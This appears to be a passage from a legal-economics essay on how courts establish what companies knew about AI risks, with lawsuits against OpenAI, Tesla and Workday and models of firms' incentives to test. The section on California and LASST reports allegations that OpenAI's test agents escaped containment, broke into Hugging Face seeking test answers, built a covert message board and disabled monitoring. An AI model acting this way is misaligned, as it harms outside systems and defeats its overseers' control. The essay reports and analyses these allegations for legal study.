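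One of their examples shows why prediction is an imperfect proxy for knowledge. In October 2023 a self-driving Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who was trapped beneath it. Its sensors had detected and tracked her, but its software misclassified the collision and carried out a routine manoeuvre to pull over. The car had much of the information a human driver would have needed, but nothing in it represented the fact that she was pinned underneath. It makes more sense to ask why the company had not designed and tested the manoeuvre for that situation than to say that Cruise knew she was there, which would be misleading. The diagram could help a court find out who made those choices, but it could not show that any of them knew about the danger.

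Scholars disagree about how much the law needs such devices. Mukherjee and Chang describe an "accountability chasm", while Petrin thinks courts can usually trace harm to a company's failures in design, testing, warnings or supervision. He identifies two narrow gaps: unforeseeable harm that occurs despite reasonable care, and offences that require knowledge or intent that nobody at the company had. His view is more convincing for compensation than for criminal law, where the second gap may be wider than he suggests.

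### What directors must arrange to know

Company law can also require directors to arrange for information to reach them. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, shareholders can sue directors who in bad faith fail to set up any system for reporting central risks to the board, or who knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. According to the complaint, the board had no committee, regular process or schedule for monitoring food safety. Directors of a for-profit hospital chain that relied on AI triage might face a similar claim if the board received no reports about it.

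Petrin finds that judges have given hardly any specific guidance on directors' duties over AI. He expects cases brought by injured outsiders to help fill the gap, because the failures a company is liable for indicate what its board should supervise. If courts begin holding hospitals liable for not counting missed emergencies, for example, directors will find it harder to argue that they had no reason to ask for the count. Petrin does not think AI has transformed directors' duties so far, but he suggests that the law may eventually focus on the company itself and give managers' personal fault only a marginal role.

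These duties give patients only a limited remedy. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, and bad faith is much harder to prove than carelessness. But the duties cover a failure to set up a reporting system, which the ICTY's standard for commanders mostly leaves unpunished. They also affect what the company knows, because once a board receives a monthly count of missed emergencies, the company knows the count even under the strict "directing mind" rule.

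## How AI lawsuits try to prove what a company knew

Plaintiffs suing over AI usually start without access to the company's records, so they have to use public information to describe what it knew. They put this account in a complaint, the document that opens a civil case, but a complaint proves nothing by itself. A judge who lets a case proceed at this stage normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only that the law would offer a remedy if they were. Most of the cases below are against OpenAI and consist of allegations. A case against Tesla has produced a verdict, and one against Workday preliminary rulings.

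### California and the Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack. The agents running on the model were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED's account of OpenAI's explanation, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. The company was both developer and deployer, since it had built the model and was using it in its own tests.

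California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. Knowledge matters more to the nuisance claim, because California's Unfair Competition Law generally applies whether or not a business knew it was doing wrong. When a state appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), it relied on the fact that they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bonta likewise alleges OpenAI "knowingly" developed and tested its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

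He relies mainly on three allegations, which Smalley describes:

- OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- It deliberately omits or removes, while training and experimenting, protections that it builds into its public models.
- It ignored obvious signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped.

The 80 incidents show what OpenAI knew in July only if they happened, and somebody noticed them, before then. The same is true of another disclosure that Bonta cites. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The October report can't prove what anyone knew three months earlier, but it may help persuade a judge that the danger continues and justifies a court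 order.

OpenAI knew about the missing protections because it left them out on purpose. A filter that stops a model from hacking would spoil a test of how well the model can hack. A laboratory that studies live viruses takes a similar risk, and both should be judged by whether their containment is good enough. The allegation about warning signs is therefore the most important of the three. If employees saw that the containment had failed and carried on, OpenAI was in a much worse position than if the signs were in logs that nobody had read.

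Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them and restore money that people lost. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total $200,000 per defendant if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, but the order to change its practices may matter more to the company than the penalties.

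OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit singled OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This argument works better against a claim that OpenAI was careless than against a claim that it knew about the problem, because it suggests that OpenAI did no worse than its competitors but also that it knew.

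### Who "knowingly" broke in?

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same intrusion. It alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST relies on California's computer-crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the dates in the complaint.

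| Date in 2026 | What LASST alleges |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in an internal software tool |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the tool |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised tool offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the evaluations, and agents quickly rebuild a covert message board |
| 10–11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |

The entries for 5 and 7 July are the most useful to LASST because they describe what OpenAI did, not just what its agents did. If employees took the tool offline because they realized that agents had seized it, they had a specific warning about those agents when they restarted the tests, much as Marjorie Knoller had about her dogs. If they took it offline because of some unexplained fault, they knew much less. Even if they did realize that agents had seized the tool, they may have been reckless about a break-in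 without being practically certain that one would follow.

LASST could also try to prove knowledge from the agents' own reasoning. It quotes passages in which some agents recognized that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If a court attributed an agent's state of mind to the company that ran it, as Diamantis would like, OpenAI might have acted knowingly even if no employee knew what was happening.

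Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and the section does not attribute an AI system's "knowledge" to its owner. LASST still has to prove the knowledge that the computer-crime statute requires.

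The case may end before a court reaches that question, because LASST was not the company that the agents hacked and must show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorized access, including by agents, and no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

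### What Florida says Sam Altman knew

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicides, helped people plan killings and made children dependent on it, and that OpenAI advertised it as safe. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had earlier opened an investigation of OpenAI and expanded it to cover possible criminal charges (Rohrer (2026), *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). In September he said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (News Service of Florida (2026), *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*). He may doubt that existing offences are enough, since aiding a crime generally requires intending it to succeed.

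In the civil case, Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, so it cannot rely only on what other people at OpenAI knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) starts with Altman's own statements. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and he later said he worried about AI that could design pathogens or hack into computers. These statements are weak evidence because fearing human extinction does not show that he knew OpenAI's chatbot would advise a teenager on hiding a rope burn.

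The allegations about particular decisions are stronger. Florida alleges that in December 2022 Altman assured OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved many features of GPT-4, and that when the board asked for proof, it learned that the panel had not approved some of them. Florida also alleges that in 2023 Altman told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers thought another model did not need a safety review, and that the general counsel, when asked about this, was "confused where sam got that impression".

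The most important episode is the launch of GPT-4o. Florida alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, moved its own launch up to the day before, and evaluated GPT-4o for one week instead of the months that were necessary. Florida also alleges that safety staff asked for more time and that Altman personally overruled them. If this is true, Altman knew that the testing was incomplete and that the people responsible for it objected.

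Florida has not yet had to prove any of its allegations. The attorney general's office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief". Much of the account of Altman's conduct comes from a *New Yorker* article and other press reports. The state would need documents or witnesses to prove that account at trial.

Florida may not need to prove actual knowledge, though. Its consumer-protection statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation, and it treats a violation as willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. "Willful" therefore covers carelessness as well as deliberate wrongdoing. The state's gross negligence claim similarly alleges that the defendants "were aware, or should have been aware" of the danger. Fraud ordinarily requires more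 than proof that a defendant should have known, and Florida brings its fraud claim against OpenAI but not Altman.

Another part of the case does depend on actual knowledge. Florida uses a federal children's privacy law to argue that OpenAI's practices are unfair. That law covers general-audience services that have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's personal data. Florida infers this knowledge from widespread reports that children under 13 use ChatGPT. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI knew it had *some* young users, but they do not show that it knew any particular user was a child. A record of a user telling ChatGPT that she was nine would be much better evidence.

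### One week of testing

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, make the same allegation about GPT-4o's shortened testing in a lawsuit they filed against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he got around its safeguards.

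The argument from shortened testing is that OpenAI knew the model had received less testing than such a model needed, so it must have known that serious flaws might remain. That would support a finding of recklessness if the risk was substantial and OpenAI had no good reason to take it. It does not show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would help a suicidal boy end his life. For most claims, the family must also show that proper testing would have made a difference. Testers who spent three months on short conversations might still have missed a danger that appeared only after weeks of conversation with the same person.

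Some of the evidence also dates from after the harm. Florida quotes OpenAI's admission that an update to GPT-4o had made the chatbot "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published the admission on 29 April 2025, after Adam's death and almost a year after GPT-4o's release. It may support claims by people harmed later, but it is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew when it launched the model.

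The Raines have better evidence of what OpenAI could have known about Adam himself. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. These flags resemble the alert in the hospital's shared inbox. Other warnings come directly from users. Paul Hebert, who is suing OpenAI over psychological harm, alleges that the company did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025 (Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*).

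Plaintiffs can also bring claims in which shortened testing matters even if it doesn't prove what the company knew. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. None of these requires proof that OpenAI actually knew of the danger. Under California law, even a strict-liability claim for failure to warn covers both risks the company knew about and risks that were knowable when it sold the product. A plaintiff can therefore use a skipped test to argue that the risk was knowable.

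### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI had much more specific knowledge in a Canadian case. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence, and that some employees had wanted to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. It said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious harm.

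British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny, the province alleges that a warning to the police could have prevented the shooting. If the *Journal* is right, people at OpenAI almost certainly knew about the messages. The dispute is about how much danger the messages revealed and whether knowing about them obliged OpenAI to act.

American law does not normally require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, even when they foresee it. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who realize, or by the standards of their profession should realize, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take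 reasonable care to protect that person. British Columbia could argue that a company that reads and assesses a user's violent messages is in a similar position. OpenAI could answer that it was not treating the user and had no identified victim to warn.

The rate of false alarms matters too. If only one in 10,000 people whose accounts OpenAI flags for violence goes on to attack anyone, OpenAI learns very little from a flag alone. An employee who has read several days of messages and wants to call the police knows much more. The court would need to see those messages, and ideally others that OpenAI flagged and did refer to the police.

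### Tesla's verdict and Workday's rulings

*Benavides v. Tesla* is an example of how jurors can use this kind of evidence. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

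The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers trusted Autopilot too much and let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for. After an earlier fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017 that Tesla and other carmakers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's speed control.

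On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Only the punitive award depends on Tesla's state of mind. Florida law requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which it defines as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to "conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's safety. The jurors did not have to find that Tesla knew any particular crash would happen. The state of Florida uses the same definition in its gross negligence claim against OpenAI and has reserved the right to seek punitive damages, so *Benavides* may be a guide to what the state would have to prove. But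 a federal agency had told Tesla what the problem was and how to fix it, and most of Florida's allegations against Altman are less specific than that.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, knowledge has mattered much less. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that screened applicants with Workday's software and was rejected every time. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She let him continue with claims of disparate impact, which concern a tool's unequal effects and do not require proof that anyone intended or knew of them. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to it.

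In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings show that a plaintiff who cannot prove what a supplier intended may still have a claim if the law allows suits over results, which Texas's AI statute does not. The rulings do not establish that the software discriminates.

### Evidence from inside and outside the company

The table lists evidence from a company's own tests, systems or staff separately from warnings by outsiders. The entries are allegations or press reports, except for the *Benavides* verdict and the recommendation that preceded it.

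| Case | Inside evidence | Outside warnings |
|---|---|---|
| California | More than 80 incidents during testing; signs that agents had escaped | Not prominent |
| LASST | Compromised tool taken offline before tests resumed | Not prominent |
| Florida | Safety staff's objections to one week of testing | Reports of children using ChatGPT |
| Raine | The same shortened testing; 377 flagged messages | Not prominent |
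| Hebert | Not prominent | Four unanswered notifications |
| British Columbia | Flagged account; employees who wanted to call the police | Not prominent |
| *Benavides* | Not prominent | Safety board's 2017 recommendation |

In the suits against OpenAI, most of the evidence comes from inside the company, and plaintiffs often have it because OpenAI published it or its employees talked to journalists. LASST took much of its chronology from OpenAI's own technical report and an independent report by METR, a research nonprofit. Very little of the evidence is an ordinary test result that predicted the harm. More often, it shows that a test went wrong, that OpenAI cut a test short, or that software monitoring real users raised an alarm. A company could avoid creating some of this evidence, though not the safety board's recommendation, by testing and monitoring less. Whether lawsuits actually push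 companies to do that is a separate question.

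## Whether liability makes it rational not to test

Suppose the hospital's managers care only about money. They will evaluate the triage tool if doing so lowers their expected total spending on testing, human review and damages. Whether it does depends on the liability rule.

The calculation covers the tool's first year. As before, there is a 5% chance of the bad case, a $200,000 evaluation reveals which case the hospital is in, and human review costs $3 million and catches 90% of misses. Assume also that

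- a court would not treat managers who know only of the 5% chance as reckless or willfully blind;
- a hospital that tests, and introduces review after a bad result, has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the remaining misses except under strict liability; and
- nobody can use the written test result against the hospital. (This assumption is unrealistic, and the calculation drops it later.)

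Under strict liability, the hospital pays for every miss. If it doesn't test, it expects to pay $2.9 million, the tool's whole expected harm. If it tests, it spends $200,000 at the start. In the probable case, it then runs the tool as before and pays $2 million in damages. In the bad case, it pays $3 million for review and $2 million for the misses that the reviewers overlook. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes add $1.9 million and $250,000 to the cost of the test, for a total of $2.35 million. The hospital therefore tests, because it expects to save $550,000 by doing so.

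If the hospital is liable only for risks it knew of, it owes nothing as long as it doesn't test. Testing, with review if the result is bad, has an expected cost of $350,000. If the hospital tested and ignored a bad result, it would owe $20 million. So it doesn't test, and its patients suffer $900,000 more in expected harm.

Under a duty to test, a hospital that doesn't test is liable for the harm that testing would have prevented. In the bad case, that is the $18 million of harm from the ninety misses that reviewers would have caught. A 5% chance of owing $18 million is an expected cost of $900,000 if every family can prove its claim, while testing costs $350,000. But the families may not be able to prove their claims, so the $900,000 must be multiplied by the chance that they can. The hospital tests only if that chance exceeds about 39%.

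| Rule | Expected cost without testing | Expected cost with testing | Does the hospital test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.9 million | $2.35 million | Yes |
| Liability only for known risks | Nothing | $350,000 | No |
| Duty to test, always proved | $900,000 | $350,000 | Yes |
| Duty to test, proved one time in five | $180,000 | $350,000 | No |

The 20% chance in the last row is plausible. It would result if half of the families discovered that software was involved, half of those sued, and four in five of those who sued won. The same 39% threshold applies if courts might still find a hospital that did not test reckless or willfully blind, so a small chance of such a finding would not make testing worthwhile.

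Testing becomes more attractive the longer the tool runs unchanged. If it runs unchanged for three years, a single evaluation can prevent misses throughout that time, and the threshold falls to about 24%. But vendors update their software, and an update can make the old result worthless.

### What economists proved about finding out

Strict liability works in this example because the hospital saves as much from testing as society does. Testing costs $350,000 and prevents $900,000 of expected harm that the hospital would otherwise have to pay for, so the hospital saves $550,000.

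*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) and *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice* (Kaplow and Shavell 1992) study uninsured people who might injure others and care only about their average costs. These people can pay to learn more about their potential liability before deciding how careful to be. According to the review of this work in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle 2014), both papers found that strict liability leads such people to acquire the right amount of information and then take the right amount of care.

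Kaplow and Shavell found that a negligence rule can lead people to spend *too much* on information, because someone who learns what care the law requires, and takes it, escapes liability. Suppose all 100 missed patients in the bad case could recover from an untested hospital, including the ten whom reviewers would have overlooked anyway. That could easily happen, since each family can say that review would probably have caught the miss. The untested hospital would then expect to pay $1 million, and it would be willing to spend up to $850,000 on an evaluation that is worth only $750,000 to society. The extra $100,000 is what the hospital expects to save by no longer paying for misses that review could not have prevented.

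Shavell compared several versions of the negligence rule and concluded that the differences between them matter. In some versions the court considers only how careful the defendant was, while in others, such as a duty to test, it also considers whether the defendant should have become informed. These distinctions help little if liability depends on actual knowledge, because the hospital can then avoid liability more cheaply by not finding out.

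### Harms that only the firm could trace

*When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* (Dana, 2010) examines how far a company's liability depends on what it can learn about its own product. Its example is a wrinkle cream containing nanoparticles, engineered particles so small that they might pass through the skin and lodge in the organs. Few people know which creams contain them or keep a record of the creams they have used. If a user falls ill decades later, her illness may have many other possible causes. Asbestos, by contrast, causes a distinctive disease that victims could trace to it.

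In Dana's model, the company can study the cream before launch, after launch, or both, and each study takes time. He finds that the threat of liability is more likely to discourage research when

- victims are unlikely to trace their injuries to the product without the company's own research; and
- the legal standard is close to requiring actual knowledge.

He thinks American courts mostly apply a "should have known" standard to manufacturers, but that a company's lack of actual knowledge still helps it a great deal in court. Harm from the triage tool is similarly hard to trace, because a patient's family may never learn that software was involved.

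Liability can also discourage testing after launch, because a test can expose harm that has already happened. Suppose families have a 60% chance of proving that the hospital breached its duty to test. Before launch, the hospital would test the tool, because testing costs $350,000 and the expected damages without it are $540,000. Now suppose the hospital has already run the tool for a year without testing. A bad result would help last year's families too, and might raise their chance of winning from 60% to 90%. That adds $270,000 to the expected cost of testing, which is more than the $190,000 that testing saves in the coming year. The managers therefore leave the tool untested for another year, even though testing would help future patients as much as it would have at launch.

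### Firms that cannot pay

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a developer that decides how novel to make an algorithm and whether to try it on a small group before releasing it to everyone. More novel algorithms are more useful but have less predictable side effects, such as making fraud easier. A trial reveals these side effects perfectly. The developer suffers from them like everyone else, but ignores their effect on other people.

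Without liability, the developer sometimes releases an algorithm immediately when a trial would be better for society. If it must pay for all the harm to others, which amounts to strict liability, it makes the socially best choices about novelty, testing and release. But if the law caps the payment at the developer's revenue from the algorithm, the developer makes the algorithm too novel and tests too little, because others bear the worst losses. Guerreiro and colleagues find that combining capped liability with mandatory testing solves this problem whenever testing is worthwhile for society.

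The cap also matters for the hospital. Suppose it can lose at most $8 million before it goes bankrupt. Under strict liability, an untested hospital now expects to lose $2.3 million, which is 95% of $2 million plus 5% of $8 million. Testing still costs $2.35 million in all, so the hospital doesn't test.

If a duty to test is fully enforced, the hospital saves money by testing. Testing costs $350,000, while not testing carries a 5% chance of losing $8 million, an expected loss of $400,000. Ramakrishnan makes the same argument about AI developers facing catastrophic claims. A company that takes reasonable care can escape liability for negligence, so care is worth the cost even if the company could never afford the damages. This advantage over strict liability is limited. If the hospital can lose no more than $7 million, its expected loss from not testing is at most $350,000, the cost of testing,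 so even a fully enforced duty gives it no financial reason to test.

### Making firms publish what they find

A duty to disclose test results can also reduce testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Customers are suspicious when a firm publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it found something bad or never tested, so the firm loses less by staying silent than by publishing a bad result. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm has to publish whatever it finds, which makes testing less attractive.

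Suppose a private hospital faces no liability and an evaluation costs $200,000. Publishing a good result would bring in $300,000 of extra profit, and publishing a bad one would lose it $4 million. If disclosure is voluntary, the hospital can withhold a bad result, so it tests because the 95% chance of a good one is worth $285,000. If disclosure is mandatory, it must subtract a 5% chance of losing $4 million. That reduces the expected gain to $85,000, which is less than the evaluation costs, so the hospital doesn't test and the public learns nothing.

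Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory disclosure can still be better overall, because customers benefit from seeing bad results, and this may outweigh the loss of testing. They find the same trade-off under negligence, because firms that take proper care don't have to compensate their customers, who therefore still want to know about the risks. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference in their model, because customers expect full compensation and so don't care how dangerous the product is. That assumption doesn't fit emergency patients, because compensation to their families wouldn't make up for their deaths.

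The trade-off would disappear if the state could dictate exactly what firms test, but regulators rarely know enough to do that. Polinsky and Shavell mention an American rule that required bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

### The cost of the record

The calculation so far leaves out the risk that the written test results will be used against the hospital. A plaintiff's lawyer would ask for them. Testing saves the hospital $550,000 when the duty to test is fully enforced, so it stops being worthwhile if the written results add more than that to the hospital's expected liability.

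That is not a large amount. After testing, the hospital still misses about ten patients a year, both in the probable case and in the bad case, where reviewers overlook a tenth of the hundred misses. The limit is therefore $55,000 per missed patient. If the record gave each family an 11% chance of winning $500,000 in punitive damages, testing would no longer save the hospital money. A memo explaining that ten missed emergencies a year cost less than human review may apply the Hand formula correctly, but it would look terrible to a jury.

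Ramakrishnan thinks this is a serious problem for liability as a way of governing AI. A company that investigates its product's risks can offer the investigation as proof of reasonable care, but it also creates what he calls "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys". The records may show that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. Makers of other dangerous products have similar incentives, but regulators often require them to test and report. He argues that AI developers in the United States lack such a regime, so their incentives are probably worse. (Illinois's new law on yearly audits is an early exception.)

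He doubts that strict liability would help much. Plaintiffs would still want evidence of carelessness, both to win punitive damages and to persuade juries to award more for pain and suffering. This weakens the table's favourable result for strict liability. Testing saves the hospital $550,000 under that rule too, so under either rule testing becomes unprofitable if the record adds more than that to the hospital's expected liability. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would have a serious drawback, since compensation alone may not make companies careful enough.

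Strict liability could make matters worse, because the company pays for every injury that someone can trace to it. Suppose that 60% of families can connect a miss to an untested tool, but that the evaluation's records would raise this to 80%. Under strict liability, a hospital that doesn't test expects to pay 60% of $2.9 million, or $1.74 million. If it tests, it pays $350,000 for testing and possible review, plus 80% of the $2 million of harm that remains, or $1.95 million in all, so it is better off not testing. Under a duty to test, a hospital that doesn't test expects to pay 60% of the $900,000 of harm that testing would have prevented, or $540,000. It is better off testing, which costs $350,000 however many families trace their injuries, because a hospital that took reasonable care owes them nothing.

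Ramakrishnan gives an example from AI development. A developer can offer a model through its own servers, which can log how people use it, or publish the model for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model he used. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the developer must weigh this advantage against a greater chance that a jury will find the release careless, a risk it doesn't face under strict liability.

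This argument is correct about traceability, but under strict liability families don't have to prove that the hospital failed to test, or that testing would have changed anything, so more of them should win. If 70% of families could recover damages under strict liability but only 30% could prove a breach of the duty to test, and records made no difference to either figure, the hospital would test only under strict liability. Which rule encourages more testing depends on whether it is harder to prove carelessness or to trace the injury.

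Test records can also help a company in court, so companies' fear of them can be overstated. When the Raines sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health. Ramakrishnan found that when AI developers were sued over their models' dangerous behaviour, they consistently argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. A company that had run no tests would find that defence much harder to make.

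### What the calculation leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that managers care only about money, since most people who run hospitals don't want their patients to die. If managers gave a dollar of harm to patients even half the weight of a dollar in their budget, they would test without any threat of liability, because testing would cost $350,000 and prevent $900,000 of harm, which they would value at $450,000. Ramakrishnan warns against assuming either that AI companies act purely from self-interest or that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

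Firms also need to know whether their systems work. Guerreiro and colleagues note that developers regularly run trials to learn how useful an algorithm is to its users. Such trials may not reveal harm to anyone else. The hospital will find out whether the triage tool shortens its queues, but that measurement doesn't include a patient who goes home and dies. The tool's vendor has a stronger reason to count misses if hospitals refuse to buy without seeing the count. Unlike a patient arriving by ambulance, a large buyer can ask whether the vendor has tested the tool and make disclosure a condition of the contract, so a vendor with a bad result can't pretend it never tested.

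A hospital may want a reputation for careful testing, but it may also fear a newspaper story about what the tests found. Ramakrishnan says much of the reluctance to investigate comes from such market pressure, which the prospect of lawsuits strengthens.

Insurance can remove the incentive to test even under strict liability. If an insurer pays all the damages and charges every hospital the same premium, testing saves a hospital nothing. The incentive returns if the insurer charges $2.9 million to hospitals that don't test and $2 million to hospitals that test and promise to introduce review if they need it. A hospital that tests and makes this promise then saves $900,000 on its premium, spends an expected $350,000 on testing and review, and is again $550,000 better off.

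But a cautious hospital may not want to test before it buys insurance, because a bad result could raise its premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this "classification risk". If the insurer bases the premium on the test result, a hospital that tests will probably spend $2.2 million in total, including the evaluation, but has a 5% chance of spending $5.2 million. A hospital that doesn't test can insure for a predictable $2.9 million. Testing is cheaper on average, but a hospital that could not survive a $5.2 million year might reasonably choose not to test. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when insurance is available, staying uninformed can be the better choice for a potential injurer under both strict liability and negligence, even if the information is free.

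## What firms did when their own findings could be used against them

A hospital that fears creating evidence against itself could leave the triage tool untested, have testers report by word of mouth so that it has no document to hand over, or accept a written report and have its lawyers keep it from patients' families. Leaving the tool untested is the worst of these for patients, because nobody learns how often it fails. Research on real firms provides good evidence that lawyers keep findings off paper, and some evidence that they keep written findings secret. The evidence that firms avoid looking for problems at all is weaker, but this behaviour is also the hardest to observe.

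### Breach investigations without reports

The most detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity. After hackers break into a company's network, the company usually hires forensic investigators to find out how they got in. Customers may sue over stolen data, and American courts let them demand relevant documents. A report showing that the company had failed to update its software would greatly help their case. But if a lawyer hires the investigators to help her give legal advice, legal privilege may protect what they write.

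Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, examined how investigations change when a firm's findings could be used against it. Between 2020 and 2022 they interviewed 28 lawyers, 20 investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, used the same 69 interviews, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

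None of the 23 lawyers questioned in detail always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". When lawyers did want a report, they usually helped write it. A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days over whether a report could call a server vulnerable.

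Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If a report listed nine improvements, the client made three of them, and hackers later got in through a gap that one of the other six would have closed, the report would be strong evidence of negligence. Many lawyers therefore preferred investigators to give their recommendations orally.

A court decision seems to have made written reports rarer. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report about a data breach, even though an outside law firm had commissioned it. The evidence for the change is one lawyer's recollection that three-quarters of investigations produced a written report before the decision and at most a quarter did afterwards.

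Companies still investigated breaches because they had to get the hackers out of their networks, but the lack of a written report mattered more afterwards. Investigators pointed out that they cannot read a client 7,000 internet addresses to block, that employees who hear a briefing may leave the company, and that IT managers use written reports to argue for bigger budgets. Most of the lawyers thought clients were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice. Neither paper measured whether companies without reports suffered more breaches later.

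Lawyers were also more willing to request a report when the client had been breached despite good security. Firms with poor security, which had the most to learn, were less likely to get one.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it, but the lawyers they interviewed came from 70% of the law firms that had relationships with more than two major cyber insurers. Fear of lawsuits may not be the only cause. Woods and colleagues found that insurers typically negotiated a discount of about 30% from investigators, which may leave less time for writing. Breach lawyers also have a commercial reason to emphasize confidentiality, since it is much of what they offer. Few breaches lead to litigation, so their caution probably prevents many reports that no plaintiff would have requested.

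Security tests before a breach are a closer parallel to the hospital's evaluation. Lawyers tried to control these documents too. Several tried to prevent assessments that showed a client's security in a bad light, and one told testers to leave their report as a draft after terrible results. But most of the people interviewed thought the risk of lawsuits rarely stopped companies from testing. One lawyer reasoned that a test was unlikely to identify the very flaw hackers later used, and that the gain in security was worth the risk.

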